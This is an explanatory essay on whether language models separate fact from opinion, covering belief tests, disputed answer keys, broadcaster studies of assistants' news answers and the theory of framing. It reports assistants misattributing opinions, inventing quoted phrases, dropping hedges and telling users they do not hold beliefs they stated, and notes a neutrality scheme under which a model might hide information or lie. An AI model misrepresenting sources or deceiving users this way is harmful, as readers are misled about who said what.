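Some coverage presented this as a failure to separate fact from opinion. The science news site Scimex used the headline *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, introduced the study with the difference between stating a fact and expressing an opinion. Stanford's own article, *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), had a more accurate title.

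KaBLE can't show whether a model separates fact from opinion, because its seed sentences are all factual claims, true or false. The belief questions test whether a model will acknowledge that a speaker believes something false, and a model could fail all of them and still label opinions perfectly. Scimex's summary got the models' error backwards, describing it as a failure to correct false beliefs. According to the press release printed below the summary, the models corrected the user instead of acknowledging the belief.

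There is also a reasonable defence of the models. Someone who has just written "I believe that the Earth is 8,000 years old" knows whether they believe it, so "Do I believe that?" is an odd question to ask next. A listener will look for another meaning, most likely a request to hear whether the belief is right. Sample replies that Suzgun and colleagues published fit this explanation. Some models corrected the claim, and others inferred from the question that the user did not really hold the belief. A person might well react in the same way.

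The third-person results support this defence. Newer models did almost as well when Mary's belief was false as when it was true, so they can evidently handle the idea that someone believes something false. Unlike the user, Mary is not in the conversation and has not asked for help. GPT-4o's 98.2% on users' true beliefs doesn't rule out the odd question as the problem, because a true belief gives a model nothing to correct.

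Even so, some of the replies were bad. A model can acknowledge a belief and correct it by answering, "Yes, you've said that you do, but the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old." Telling users that they don't believe what they just said they believe is wrong, however strange the question. It could also do harm because, according to Nature Asia, mental health doctors often need to acknowledge a patient's false belief to diagnose and treat them. KaBLE most likely exposed a habit of correcting users who asked for something else. A tester could check this by telling the models to report only what the user claims to believe. If the gap between true and false beliefs then closed, the models had misread the question.

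### When the labels are disputed

CheckThat! tests something close to fact and opinion, but its results depend on a disputed answer key. Elbouanani and colleagues scored no higher than 0.55 on the Arabic practice sentences for 2025, whichever model or prompt they used, although they scored 0.84 on the Arabic sentences from 2023. They translated the 2025 sentences into English in case the language was the problem, but the score stayed below 0.6.

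The team then checked the labels. The answer key classed an invitation to watch a live broadcast of the World Cup opening as subjective. It classed a rousing call for other fronts to unite with the Palestinians against "the enemy" as objective, although the rules treat politically charged language as subjective. One member of the team, a native speaker of Arabic, relabelled a few sentences and the score rose to 0.65, so bad labels were probably part of the problem. But the relabeller belonged to the team that built the system and may have shared its reading of the rules. Relabelling by outsiders would be better evidence.

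Ruggeri and colleagues' examples of the task include a similar puzzle. A Ukrainian sentence in which Trump says that Europe has a big problem with immigration is labelled objective, in line with the rule on quotations. Another, in which a vice-chancellor believes that European regulation is not coping, is labelled subjective. Perhaps the annotator thought that the rule covered only direct quotation. A model that labelled both sentences objective would be marked wrong on the second, although its answer would be defensible.

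Errors in an answer key also make high scores hard to interpret. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a model that makes no mistakes scores 90%, and a model that scores 95% must have matched some of the wrong labels. It could learn to do this from training sentences that were mislabeled in the same way.

One solution is to stop treating a single label as the truth. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, faced a similar problem with tests of common sense, where audits had contradicted up to a quarter of the labels in some cases. They argue that when people disagree, a high score may show only that a model resembles whoever designed the test, so they compared models with the answers of 2,046 people. For fact and opinion, a tester could likewise keep every annotator's label and check whether the model is least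 certain about the sentences on which annotators disagree.

But the majority can also be wrong, and a model that matched most of Mettler and Mondak's respondents on the Earth's age would repeat their mistake. Mettler and Mondak used a different check for their doubtful item about ISIS losing "a significant portion" of its territory. Of the 129 people who had answered all eleven other items correctly, only seven called it an opinion. This supports the label well, although the method can't detect a mistake that affects the whole answer key.

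Scores are most informative on sentences where careful annotators agree, because a wrong label there is very likely the model's error. On disputed sentences, someone has to read the cases where the model's label differs from the answer key. The best English system scored 0.81 on sentences where agreement between annotators was 0.43, and the score alone doesn't show how much of the shortfall came from the system and how much from the key. Models released since these tests may well score higher, but their scores on the same labels would be just as hard to interpret.

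## Does a model keep fact and opinion apart in the answers it writes?

Models can label many sentences correctly once a prompt explains the labels. One of the largest tests of the answers they write themselves is the study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC that produced the NATO example. According to the EBU, between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and the AI search service Perplexity. The questions came from real audience searches, such as "Why did Justin Trudeau resign?", and were not designed to trip up the assistants. Then 271 journalists rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

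The journalists checked the answers for problems with accuracy, sourcing, context, editorialization and the separation of opinion from fact. They called a problem significant if it could materially mislead a reader. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with sourcing (31%), such as a link to a page that didn't contain the claim. Only 6% of the answers had a significant problem separating opinion from fact, but 24% had at least a minor one.

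| Assistant | Opinion and fact: significant problems | Opinion and fact: significant or minor problems | Editorialization: significant problems | Missing context: significant problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 8% | 27% | 4% | 10% |
| Copilot | 6% | 21% | 3% | 23% |
| Gemini | 6% | 24% | 11% | 13% |
| Perplexity | 6% | 24% | 7% | 10% |
| All four | 6% | 24% | 6% | 14% |

Copilot had the fewest problems with opinion and by far the most with context. The Swedish broadcaster SVT attributed the missing context to Copilot's short answers. A short answer has room for fewer opinions that could be mishandled, but it also leaves out more of what the reader needs.

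The editorialization figures cover only the 2,221 answers that used or referred to the broadcaster's own news, because the journalists were looking for opinions that readers might blame on their employer. An opinion that an assistant added to a sentence citing only Wikipedia did not count.

At a rate of 6% per answer, someone who asks ten such questions has about an even chance of getting at least one answer that seriously confuses opinion with fact, if the problems are spread evenly.

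### How strict were the journalists?

The rate of significant problems with opinion and fact ranged from 1% at one broadcaster to 17% at another. Each set of ratings covered about 120 answers. If the true rate were the same everywhere, chance would leave most sets with between 3 and 13 answers that had these problems, but the highest set had about 20. Either the assistants did worse in some languages or some journalists were stricter. The study can't separate the two, and the EBU warns against using it to compare countries.

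Some of the objections were strict. The Dutch broadcaster NOS criticised ChatGPT for writing about "positive steps in the fight against climate change", because "positive" is a value judgement. That is true, but many newspapers would readily print the phrase. Broadcasters also have a stake in the results. The EBU wants publishers to have more control over how assistants use their material, and CBC/Radio-Canada, which took part, is suing OpenAI for copyright infringement.

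Other features of the study probably made the count too low. Project teams checked that there was clear evidence for each significant problem, but the EBU describes no similar check on answers that a journalist had passed. The journalists probably missed some problems, since reviewing a single answer could take hours. Nobody rated ordinary news articles in the same way, so it is hard to judge whether 6% is worse than the rate in newspapers.

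### Plain questions and disputed ones

The EBU also ranked the questions by how many answers had a significant problem other than sourcing. Each question produced about 90 answers.

| Question | Answers with a significant problem other than sourcing |
|---|---|
| How many countries will the 2026 FIFA World Cup be played in? | 9% |
| Why does Trump want to buy Greenland? | 16% |
| Is Türkiye in the EU? | 18% |
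| Is climate change getting better? | 38% |
| Is Viktor Orbán a dictator? | 40% |
| How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake? | 47% |

The assistants did much worse on the Orbán question than on the World Cup question, as one would expect if disputed questions are harder. But the 40% includes wrong facts, altered quotations and missing context, and the EBU gives no separate figure for opinions on each question. The assistants did even worse on the earthquake question, although its answer is a number, because they do badly on stories in which the facts keep changing. They had little trouble with the politically charged Greenland question, perhaps because it is about one man's reasons, which an answer naturally attributes to him.

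Several of the bad answers about Orbán credited a source with a view it did not contain. Perplexity told the German broadcaster ARD that its news programme Tagesschau "describes Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal", but the report Perplexity cited contained no such description. Gemini put "Putin's bridgehead in the EU" in quotation marks, but the phrase was not in its source. ChatGPT wrote that the European Union had repeatedly raised concerns about the rule of law in Hungary, but cited a Swiss report that the EU was reluctant to criticise the country. Similar criticism of Orbán is common in news coverage, so the models may have written what articles about him usually contain instead of what the cited ones did.

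### How answers lose track of who said what

Copilot's answer on tariffs stated the White House's account as fact. The broadcasters counted this as a failure to separate opinion from fact, although the account is a contested factual claim. Their 6% figure includes such claims as well as opinions. The remedy for both is to name the source, which Copilot could have done here by adding "The White House says."

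Sometimes the only sign that a passage is opinion is the kind of page it comes from. When Radio France asked why people hate Tesla, Perplexity replied in part that arriving at a left-wing family dinner in a Tesla can now provoke hostile reactions. This claim came from a satirical column, but the rest of the answer was factual and nothing marked this claim as satire. Promotional material causes the same problem, even when the model is asked a factual question. When Radio-Canada asked where the 2026 World Cup would take place, Copilot used only FIFA's pages and called the tournament a "historic event for global football".

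An assistant can also name the wrong person. ChatGPT credited Svyrydenko's praise of the minerals deal to Zelensky, although the article it cited had the right name. An attribution can also mislead without being false. In an answer about Zelensky's clothes, included in the EBU's toolkit, Perplexity credited a remark to a "commentator" without saying that the commentator was a cousin of the US vice-president, JD Vance, which readers would have wanted to know.

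News organisations complained in particular that assistants attributed to them opinions they had only reported. When SVT asked whether Orbán is a dictator, Gemini wrote that "critics, including SVT and other news sources" argue that his reforms have undermined democratic institutions. SVT had only reported such criticism. Gemini also attributed to the Belgian broadcaster VRT the view that the AI revolution would not have happened without Nvidia, when VRT was quoting an economist, Tom Simonts.

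"According to SVT" can mean that SVT holds a view or only that it reported one, and an assistant that begins a citation this way can easily confuse the two. The test may have made this mistake more likely because it asked for the broadcaster's own sources, and the EBU suspects that Gemini responded by mentioning the broadcaster's name without using its reporting. Gemini credited an organisation without a link to support the claim in 54% of its answers, while no other assistant did so in more than 4%. People who ask about Orbán without naming a broadcaster may see this mistake less often.

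Some answers included opinions that weren't attributed to anyone. In an answer for the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, ChatGPT wrote that Marine Le Pen's situation "represents a turning point in French politics", as if it were an experienced political correspondent. Closing summaries seem especially prone to this. ChatGPT ended an answer for Radio France by concluding that Trump had justified his tariffs with "exaggerated figures and a controversial calculation method". It cited no source for this, but nearly everything before it came from Radio France, so a reader could easily attribute the conclusion to Radio France.

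An answer can also attribute one opinion and leave out the opposing one. Copilot answered a question about Chinese exports using a Czech Radio article based on a debate between two people with opposing views, but it included only one side.

At least 107 of the 176 significant problems with opinion and fact involved the broadcaster's own news as a source. Broadcasters generally attribute opinions carefully, so the model seems to drop many attributions when it rewrites the material. The share may be inflated because journalists know their own coverage best and notice more mistakes in it.

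### Lost qualifications

Hedges are as easy to lose as attributions. Both are short, and the sentence still reads well without them.

Soon after the Myanmar earthquake, a US Geological Survey forecasting model estimated a 35% probability that between 10,000 and 100,000 people had died. Perplexity included this range in an answer to the Italian broadcaster Rai and added that the figures "have not been officially confirmed". That makes the figures sound like an unconfirmed count, when they were an early forecast. Gemini's answer to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE was better. It said the Survey had initially estimated that the toll "could exceed 10,000", although "could" fits almost any probability.

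Other answers simplified a claim by widening it, without sounding any less certain. ChatGPT wrote in an answer to the BBC that there had been only seven cases of bird flu in "the UK and Europe", when seven was the number for the UK alone. Perplexity wrote that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, although the law neither prohibits nor permits it.

In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (2025), Uwe Peters and Benjamin Chin-Yee measured how often this happens in models' summaries of scientific research. They compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, looking for conclusions that had become broader. For instance, "The treatment reduced pain in these patients" might become "The treatment reduces pain", or advice to use it. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralized in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalization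 were almost five times as high in models' summaries as in summaries written by people.

Asking for accuracy did not solve the problem, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Judging a summary by a change of tense is fairly strict, since scientists themselves write "aspirin reduces fever" without meaning that it always does. But a reader who sees only the summary can't tell whether the finding came from forty patients or forty thousand, and the words "in these patients" would at least prompt them to wonder how many there were.

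### Partisan sites that look like local news

An attribution helps only if readers can tell who the source is. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested this before the US midterm elections, and its analysts published the results in *Politico Magazine* on 25 September 2026. They asked seven chatbots election questions involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of the answers, a partisan site was the only source named in the text.

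One of the publications, The Alaska Independent, belongs to a group called American Independent Media. Another, The Alaska Navigator, belongs to One Nation, a group aligned with the Republicans. An answer that credits a claim to The Alaska Independent attributes it correctly, but the reader will probably imagine a newsroom in Alaska. The name also resembles that of the Juneau Independent, an unrelated local news outlet.

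The share of answers citing such a site ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. If the 168 answers were divided equally, these are 7 and 17 answers out of 24, too few for a precise ranking. The questions were also designed to involve the twelve sites, so the rate for election questions in general could be much lower. NewsGuard also has a commercial interest, since it sells a browser extension that displays its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. These limitations don't explain why the chatbots almost never disclosed who was behind a site they had cited.

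Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard pointed out that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. An assistant that uses whatever it finds will therefore cite the more prolific side more often, even if the model has no preference between the parties.

The American broadcaster NPR found a similar problem in its own test (Huo, 2026, *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*). ChatGPT cited websites posing as local news in answers about competitive House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them, so an assistant can evidently do better. ChatGPT cited these sites in 19 answers, about half of those in the test, according to Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026).

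NPR asked ChatGPT which candidates in a Michigan district cared about affordability. ChatGPT put the Democrat Sean McCann first, for having the "most detailed published affordability plan", and cited a site called the Kalamazoo Beacon. All 16 stories on the site were about McCann. The ranking might be accurate, because anyone who publishes enough about one candidate's plan can make it the most detailed one available. NPR could not find out who runs the site, and ChatGPT could hardly have done so either, but it could have mentioned that the site covers only McCann.

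### Have newer assistants improved?

The BBC is the only broadcaster with results from two rounds. It found problems with opinion and fact in 12% of 362 answers generated in December 2024, and in 3% of 237 answers in the 2025 round. The drop is more impressive because the later round used free versions of the assistants, while the earlier one used paid versions of at least three of the four. However, the broadcasters had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories. Easier questions could explain part of the drop, though probably not all of it.

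Companies have since replaced the models in the 2025 study. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o during the test and had moved to GPT-5 by the time the EBU published the results. The EBU said in its press release for the study, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026 it was still relying on the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

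Forum AI, a company led by the former journalist and Meta executive Campbell Brown, tested newer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Nearly 36% contained a factual error. If no other answers failed on accuracy, more than half of the election answers failed only on bias or sources. The 90% is not comparable with the EBU's 45% because the questions and standards were different. "Bias" can also cover much more than an opinion presented as fact.

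The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden factual errors. Readers therefore can't tell from an answer's polish whether it needs checking.

The results were better in a test that NPR ran with NewsGuard in August 2026. They wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots did "surprisingly well", although some summaries in search results warranted more caution. The test measures whether a chatbot can recognise a false story. That ability is little help with a site like the Kalamazoo Beacon, where every story could be true and the reader would still need to know that someone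 had set up the site to promote a candidate.

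## Why can no answer be free of framing?

An answer can mislead without containing an error or an unattributed opinion, as ChatGPT's "25 of 219" extreme weather events did. It would be convenient if a model could avoid this by giving the facts and leaving out the framing. A short argument shows that it can't:

1. The relevant truths about almost any question exceed what a finite answer can hold, so an answer includes some and omits the rest.
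2. The included facts have to appear in some order and under some names, and readers will compare them with something, whether or not the answer supplies the comparison.
3. Each of these choices can change what a reader infers beyond the stated facts.
4. Therefore what readers infer always depends partly on how the answer makes these choices, and no answer leaves their inferences untouched.

Framing does not require intent. A language model produces one text out of many possible ones, word by word, and that is enough of a "choice" for the argument. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) similarly call framing intrinsic to human communication, because every message must take one form and not another. The only possible exception they mention is a conventional greeting such as "hello", and even that has a different effect from "salutations, your highness".

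The number of possible answers grows quickly. Suppose a user asks whether burglary in a town is getting worse, twelve facts are relevant, and the answer has room for five. The number of ways to select them is

12! / (5! × 7!) = 792

Five facts can go in 120 different orders, so there are 95,040 ways to choose five of the twelve facts and order them. With two possible wordings for each fact, the total passes three million. Most of these answers would leave much the same impression, so the count doesn't measure how much framing matters. But the facts alone can't determine the answer, since all of these versions are consistent with them. Including all twelve facts leaves nothing to select, but there are still 479,001,600 ways to order them.

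### Three true sentences about burglary

Take an invented town with 20,000 homes, where the police recorded 400 burglaries in 2015, 80 in 2024 and 100 in 2025. A writer in 2026 could summarise these figures in at least three ways:

| True sentence | Calculation | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|
| Burglaries rose by 25% last year. | (100 − 80) / 80 | Burglary is getting out of hand. |
| There was one more burglary last year for every 1,000 homes. | (100 − 80) / 20,000 | Hardly anything has changed. |
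| Burglaries have fallen by 75% in a decade. | (400 − 100) / 400 | The town has become much safer. |

The mayor will prefer to cite the 75% fall, and the mayor's opponent will prefer to cite the 25% rise. Someone deciding whether to buy a better lock would benefit from knowing that the increase was one burglary per 1,000 homes. A reader who sees only one of the three sentences can't work out the other two, because none contains all the figures.

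### How the choices affect a reader

Robert Entman, a scholar of political communication, argues in *Framing* (1993) that a writer frames a situation by selecting parts of it and making them salient, which means noticeable, meaningful or memorable. The writer does this to promote a certain view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do. Entman's example is American foreign news during the Cold War, which treated civil wars abroad as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, their "atheistic aggression" as the wrong, and American support for the other side as the remedy. He thinks omissions can matter as much as inclusions, since readers can hardly consider an explanation they have never met. In the burglary example, an answer suggests one cause if it follows the 25% rise with a sentence on police cuts, and another if the next sentence is about a burglar's release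 from prison.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in *Logic and Conversation* (1975) how readers get from such hints to conclusions. People normally assume that a speaker is being cooperative, which includes being relevant, informative enough and orderly. When a remark seems to fall short, they look for an unstated message that would make sense of it, which Grice called an implicature. In his best-known example, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by writing only that the student's English is excellent and his attendance regular. Readers will conclude that the student is bad at philosophy, although the letter doesn't mention his philosophical ability.

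The order of clauses can also produce an implicature. "The council cut police patrols and burglaries rose" suggests that the cuts caused the burglaries. "Burglaries rose and the council cut police patrols" suggests that the council reacted foolishly. The two sentences are logically equivalent, since "and" only requires both halves to be true.

Other inferences come from presuppositions, the things a sentence takes for granted. "The police have stopped ignoring burglaries" and "The police have not stopped ignoring burglaries" both presuppose that the police used to ignore them. Because denying the sentence leaves the presupposition in place, readers may accept it without noticing. Users' questions contain presuppositions too. If someone asks why the police can't control burglary, an answer that goes straight to a list of reasons implies that they can't.

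Names carry associations. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which Americans read instructions that used one of five labels for people living in the United States without authorisation, then rated how warmly they felt towards them. Participants gave colder ratings after reading "illegal aliens", "illegal immigrants" or "undocumented aliens" than after "undocumented immigrants" or "noncitizens". A writer who mentions these people has to call them something, and every available term stresses some aspect of their situation.

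Sometimes a writer's choice of word determines what kind of thing readers take the subject to be. In 2020 *The Economist* posted on Twitter that Americans viewed the US Postal Service favourably despite its billions in losses. A user replied that a service costs money and doesn't lose it, and that nobody describes the military as losing $750 billion a year. The user did not dispute the amount. Calling the money "losses" encourages readers to judge the Postal Service as a business, while calling it "costs" encourages them to ask whether the service is worth paying for.

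Finally, a fact looks different depending on the baseline (the starting point for a comparison) and the comparison class (the group of similar cases). If the invented town had 105 burglaries in 2023, 2024 was an unusually good year and the 25% rise only brought burglary back to about its earlier level. A total of 100 burglaries a year looks low if similar towns have 300 and alarming if they have 30.

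The grammar of a comparison can affect what readers infer. In another experiment that Flusberg and colleagues report, participants read about a study in which boys and girls had done equally well in mathematics tests. After reading "girls do just as well as boys at math", they tended to think that boys had more natural ability, and after "boys do just as well as girls at math", they tended to think that girls did. Participants apparently took the group named second as the standard that the other had reached. The wording "girls and boys do equally well at math" removed the effect, so careful wording can prevent a particular unwanted inference. But that sentence still compares children by sex, when the writer could have compared them by school or family income.

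Only one premise of the argument, that these choices can change inferences, needs evidence from psychology, and some famous evidence for it is shaky. In a 1974 study, people who had watched films of car crashes estimated an average speed of 40.8 miles per hour when the question about speed used the verb "smashed", and 31.8 when it used "contacted". According to Flusberg and colleagues, later studies have not consistently replicated this. Other researchers also failed to replicate a finding that asking Californians about being "a voter" instead of about voting raised turnout from 81.8% to 95.5%. Entman warns that a frame in a text does not guarantee an effect on its audience, and a reader who already knows all the relevant facts may be unaffected. The argument still holds, because it requires only that the choices can influence some readers. How much they do so in generated answers has to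 be measured.

### The same information in different words

The three burglary sentences are an example of emphasis framing, which stresses some true and relevant considerations over others. Entman cites a similar case from opinion polling. Most Americans supported the rights of people with AIDS when a survey question stressed civil liberties, and most supported mandatory testing when another stressed public health. These responses can be consistent, because each question reminded people of something different they cared about.

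Equivalence framing is more puzzling because the information stays the same. "80% of patients survive" and "20% of patients die" are logically equivalent, since whenever one is true the other must be too. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), produced the best-known example. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group read about lives saved and the other about deaths:

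| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 people will be saved: 72% chose this | 1/3 chance that all 600 will be saved, 2/3 chance that nobody will: 28% |
| Deaths (155 people) | 400 people will die: 22% chose this | 1/3 chance that nobody will die, 2/3 chance that all 600 will: 78% |

The certain programme is the same in both rows, because if 200 of the 600 people survive, the other 400 die. The risky programme is also the same in both rows, and on average it would save 200 people too. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by a general tendency to avoid risks when the outcomes look like gains and to accept them when they look like losses. They compared a change of frame to a change of viewpoint in a landscape. One mountain may look taller than another from one side of a valley and shorter from the other, but a good observer knows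 that their heights have not changed. Tversky and Kahneman thought that a rational person's preference, likewise, should not reverse when only the description changes.

Some researchers have questioned whether the descriptions are equivalent. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will be saved. If readers do take it that way, wording matters even more, because a sentence that seems to restate a fact might convey a different one. A writer can prevent this reading by stating both numbers.

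### What a speaker's wording reveals

Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson argued in 2003 that people who respond differently to equivalent descriptions often aren't making a mistake, because a speaker's choice of description is itself evidence. In their experiments, participants were more likely to describe a glass by how empty it was if it had started out full, and a medical treatment by its death rate if that rate was higher than usual. Other participants could infer the starting point from the description alone.

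People tend to mention what there is more of than they expected. *Framing Effects and Rationality* (Sher and McKenzie, 2008) reports an experiment in which some participants rolled a die with one black side and five white ones, and others rolled a die with five black sides and one white. The experimenters had secretly weighted the dice. When the six rolls came out as three black and three white, 83% of those whose die had one black side reported that it "came up black three out of six times", compared with 36% of those whose die had five.

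A listener can use this pattern. Sher and McKenzie give the general rule in terms of probabilities. Let C be some fact about the background, and let "A" and "B" be two equivalent ways of describing a result:

if P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

If speakers choose description A over description B more often when C is true, then a listener should think C more likely after hearing A than after hearing B. Suppose a listener doesn't know which die a participant rolled and considers both equally likely. After hearing "black three out of six times", the listener should think the chance that black was the rare colour is 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or about 70%. After hearing "white three out of six times", it should be only about 21%. The two reports are logically equivalent, but it would be irrational to treat them alike. For the same reason, a patient who hears "20% of patients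 die" has some reason to suspect that the death rate is high for such treatments.

Sher and McKenzie do not know whether this also explains the disease problem. In a preliminary experiment, they asked people which programme they preferred and then had them describe both to an imaginary committee. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81% described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. A listener could infer something about a speaker's preference from the wording, but speakers usually described the gamble in terms of both lives saved and deaths, which the original problem does not do.

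This kind of inference depends on a link between a speaker's words and what the speaker knows. A doctor who talks about deaths has probably seen the rates for other treatments. A language model may have learned the link from doctors' writing, or it may use "mortality" merely because the user's question did. In the second case the wording is no evidence of whether the death rate is unusual, but a reader used to human speakers may still infer that it is. A true sentence can therefore mislead a reader who interprets it sensibly.

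### Perspectives and stories

The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes a perspective as an open-ended disposition to notice certain things and to explain and respond to them in certain ways. Two people can believe the same facts about burglary and still have different perspectives, if one keeps noticing the thieves and the other the unemployment. Metaphors pass on perspectives efficiently. Flusberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had read about crime as a "beast" were more likely to recommend extra police and jails than people who had read about it as a "virus". Camp's account helps explain why correcting individual claims may not undo a frame, because readers can keep noticing what the metaphor drew their attention to.

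Rachel Fraser, a philosopher at MIT, extends this idea to narrative testimony, meaning what people learn when someone tells them a true story. She uses medieval chronicle entries that record a hard winter in 709, poor crops in 710, floods in 712, Charles's campaigns against the Saxons in 718 and 720, and great crops in 722. One writer can make the Saxon war the crisis, with Charles's victory leading to a good harvest, while another can make the flood the crisis, with the land taking ten years to recover as the fighting goes on in the background. Someone who accepts either story accepts not only the dates but also the writer's view of which events mattered and what led to what.

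Fraser adds that readers usually take the start of a story to be the normal state of affairs. In an account of the town's burglaries, 80 a year looks normal if the account begins in 2024, and 400 if it begins in 2015. She also thinks that a story can influence people who don't trust the storyteller, because they have to organise the events in the suggested way to follow it. If she is right, a warning that an assistant can make mistakes will do little to protect readers from its framing. Her claim is strongest for long, well-constructed stories, but many generated answers are closer to lists. In a 2026 talk, announced in Columbia University's *Colloquium*, Fraser asked whether speakers are responsible for the narrative frames they use, as they are for what they assert.

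Frames can also help people think well. In *Frame It Again* (2020), the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez discusses Agamemnon, the Greek king who believes that the goddess Artemis will not let his fleet sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter. When Agamemnon thinks of the sacrifice as obeying Artemis, he prefers it to failing his ships and his people. When he thinks of it as murdering his daughter, he would rather fail them. He knows that both descriptions fit the same act. He is irrational by Tversky and Kahneman's standard, but Bermúdez thinks he is responding properly to a real conflict, since each description highlights a genuine reason. A critic can reply that Agamemnon still has to decide, and that he can't settle the matter with preferences that depend on the description. Even so, he would decide worse if he had heard only one description. *Reasoning Through Narrative* similarly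 argues that stories can guide reasoning well by shaping people's sense of what is possible, probable, required or good.

### Possible ways out

Because every answer has a frame, assistants can't keep the promise, often made on their behalf, to give "just the facts". Testers also gain nothing by checking whether an answer has a frame, but they can ask which frame it has and what another frame would have led readers to believe. Some readers will find the argument obvious, since everyone knows that a text can't include everything, and it can't identify a single biased answer. It is still useful for correcting what people promise and what testers look for.

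A bare number can have almost no framing, but mainly when the question is narrow and everyone agrees on how to measure the thing in question. Questions that people argue about seldom meet both conditions. If a user asks how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup and the assistant answers "three", it is hard to find any framing, because the user has already chosen what to count and no informed person would count differently. If the user asks how many burglaries there were last year, the answer "100" doesn't specify whether this means recorded burglaries or all of them, or whether it includes sheds and shops. The reader must also decide whether 100 is a lot, probably by comparing it with whatever town comes to mind.

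Verbatim quotation doesn't escape framing either. Copilot could have solved the attribution problem by quoting Vondra's praise of NATO word for word and naming him. But it would still have quoted a supporter of NATO rather than a critic. Where the quotation starts and stops also affects the framing, as does the choice between writing that Vondra "said", "claimed" or "admitted" it.

If an assistant refuses to answer a question about burglary, it conveys no facts about burglary and so, in a sense, frames none, but readers can still learn something from the refusal. If it readily answers questions about the French elections but declines one about the Hungarian elections, a user will reasonably suspect that the Hungarian results are in dispute. As in the dice experiment, a refusal is evidence of whatever makes refusals more likely. Refusing every question would avoid this problem, because refusals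 would be equally likely on every topic, but it would make the assistant useless.

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) considers training a model until conversations with it no longer affect how people intend to vote. Such a model would in effect be trained to keep users from changing their minds, even for good reasons, and might hide important information or lie to do so. Its answers would be heavily framed, because what they left out would depend on the user's existing opinion. Stray instead prefers the answer that equal shares of each side, as large as possible, consider fair to their view. This method still chooses among framed answers, whether or not the result deserves to be called neutral.

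The most promising response is to give several frames together. An answer about the town that included the 25% rise, the one extra burglary per 1,000 homes and the 75% fall would be much less likely to mislead a reader. The writer would still have to decide which frames to include and which to put first. Entman's account of the debate before the 1991 Gulf War shows how coverage of two opposing views can still leave out other options. American news coverage gave facts and arguments for going to war soon and for trying sanctions first, but hardly presented negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait as an option. Someone who counted the arguments for war and for sanctions might have called the coverage balanced.

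Some evidence on how far extra information helps comes from a study of models as readers. In *Framing-Induced Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) asked four Chinese models to rate the severity of news events from 1 to 5 from their headlines. Compared with a plain headline about the same event, an emotional headline with an approximate number raised the ratings by 0.65 to 0.88 points, and a positive one lowered them by 0.34 to 0.52. Supplying the article along with the headline reduced the bias by 54% to 80%, depending on the model, but never removed it. People might react differently, but the result fits the argument that more context weakens the effect of framing without eliminating it.

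### Better and worse frames

Some frames are better than others. "Police recorded 100 burglaries in 2025, compared with 80 in 2024 and 400 in 2015" is better than any of the three sentences in the table, because a reader can work out both percentages from it and, given the number of homes, the rate. It still has a frame, since someone chose those three years and chose burglary over other crimes. A reasonable test is whether readers would change their conclusion if they learned what the answer left out. ChatGPT's "25 of 219" fails this test badly, because it left out how few of the events scientists could assess. The burglary sentence leaves out the figure for 2019, but knowing it would probably not change a reader's conclusion.

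The argument also does not turn facts into opinions. An assistant that decides the comparison with 2015 matters more than the comparison with 2024 is judging what the reader needs, and evidence alone may not settle that. But the judgement is about which facts to mention, and anyone can still check each fact in the police records. If the records show 100 burglaries and an assistant reports 60, the answer is wrong whichever year it uses for comparison.

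## Which frames do models use, and what sets them?

The frame of an answer can come from the model or from the user. If someone pastes in a neutral article and gets back a gloomy summary, the model added the gloom. If someone asks why a treatment doesn't work and gets a list of its failures, much of the frame was already in the question. Researchers separate the two by comparing what a model writes with a source or a neutral request, or by rewording the question while keeping the facts the same.

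### Summaries that change the tone of their source

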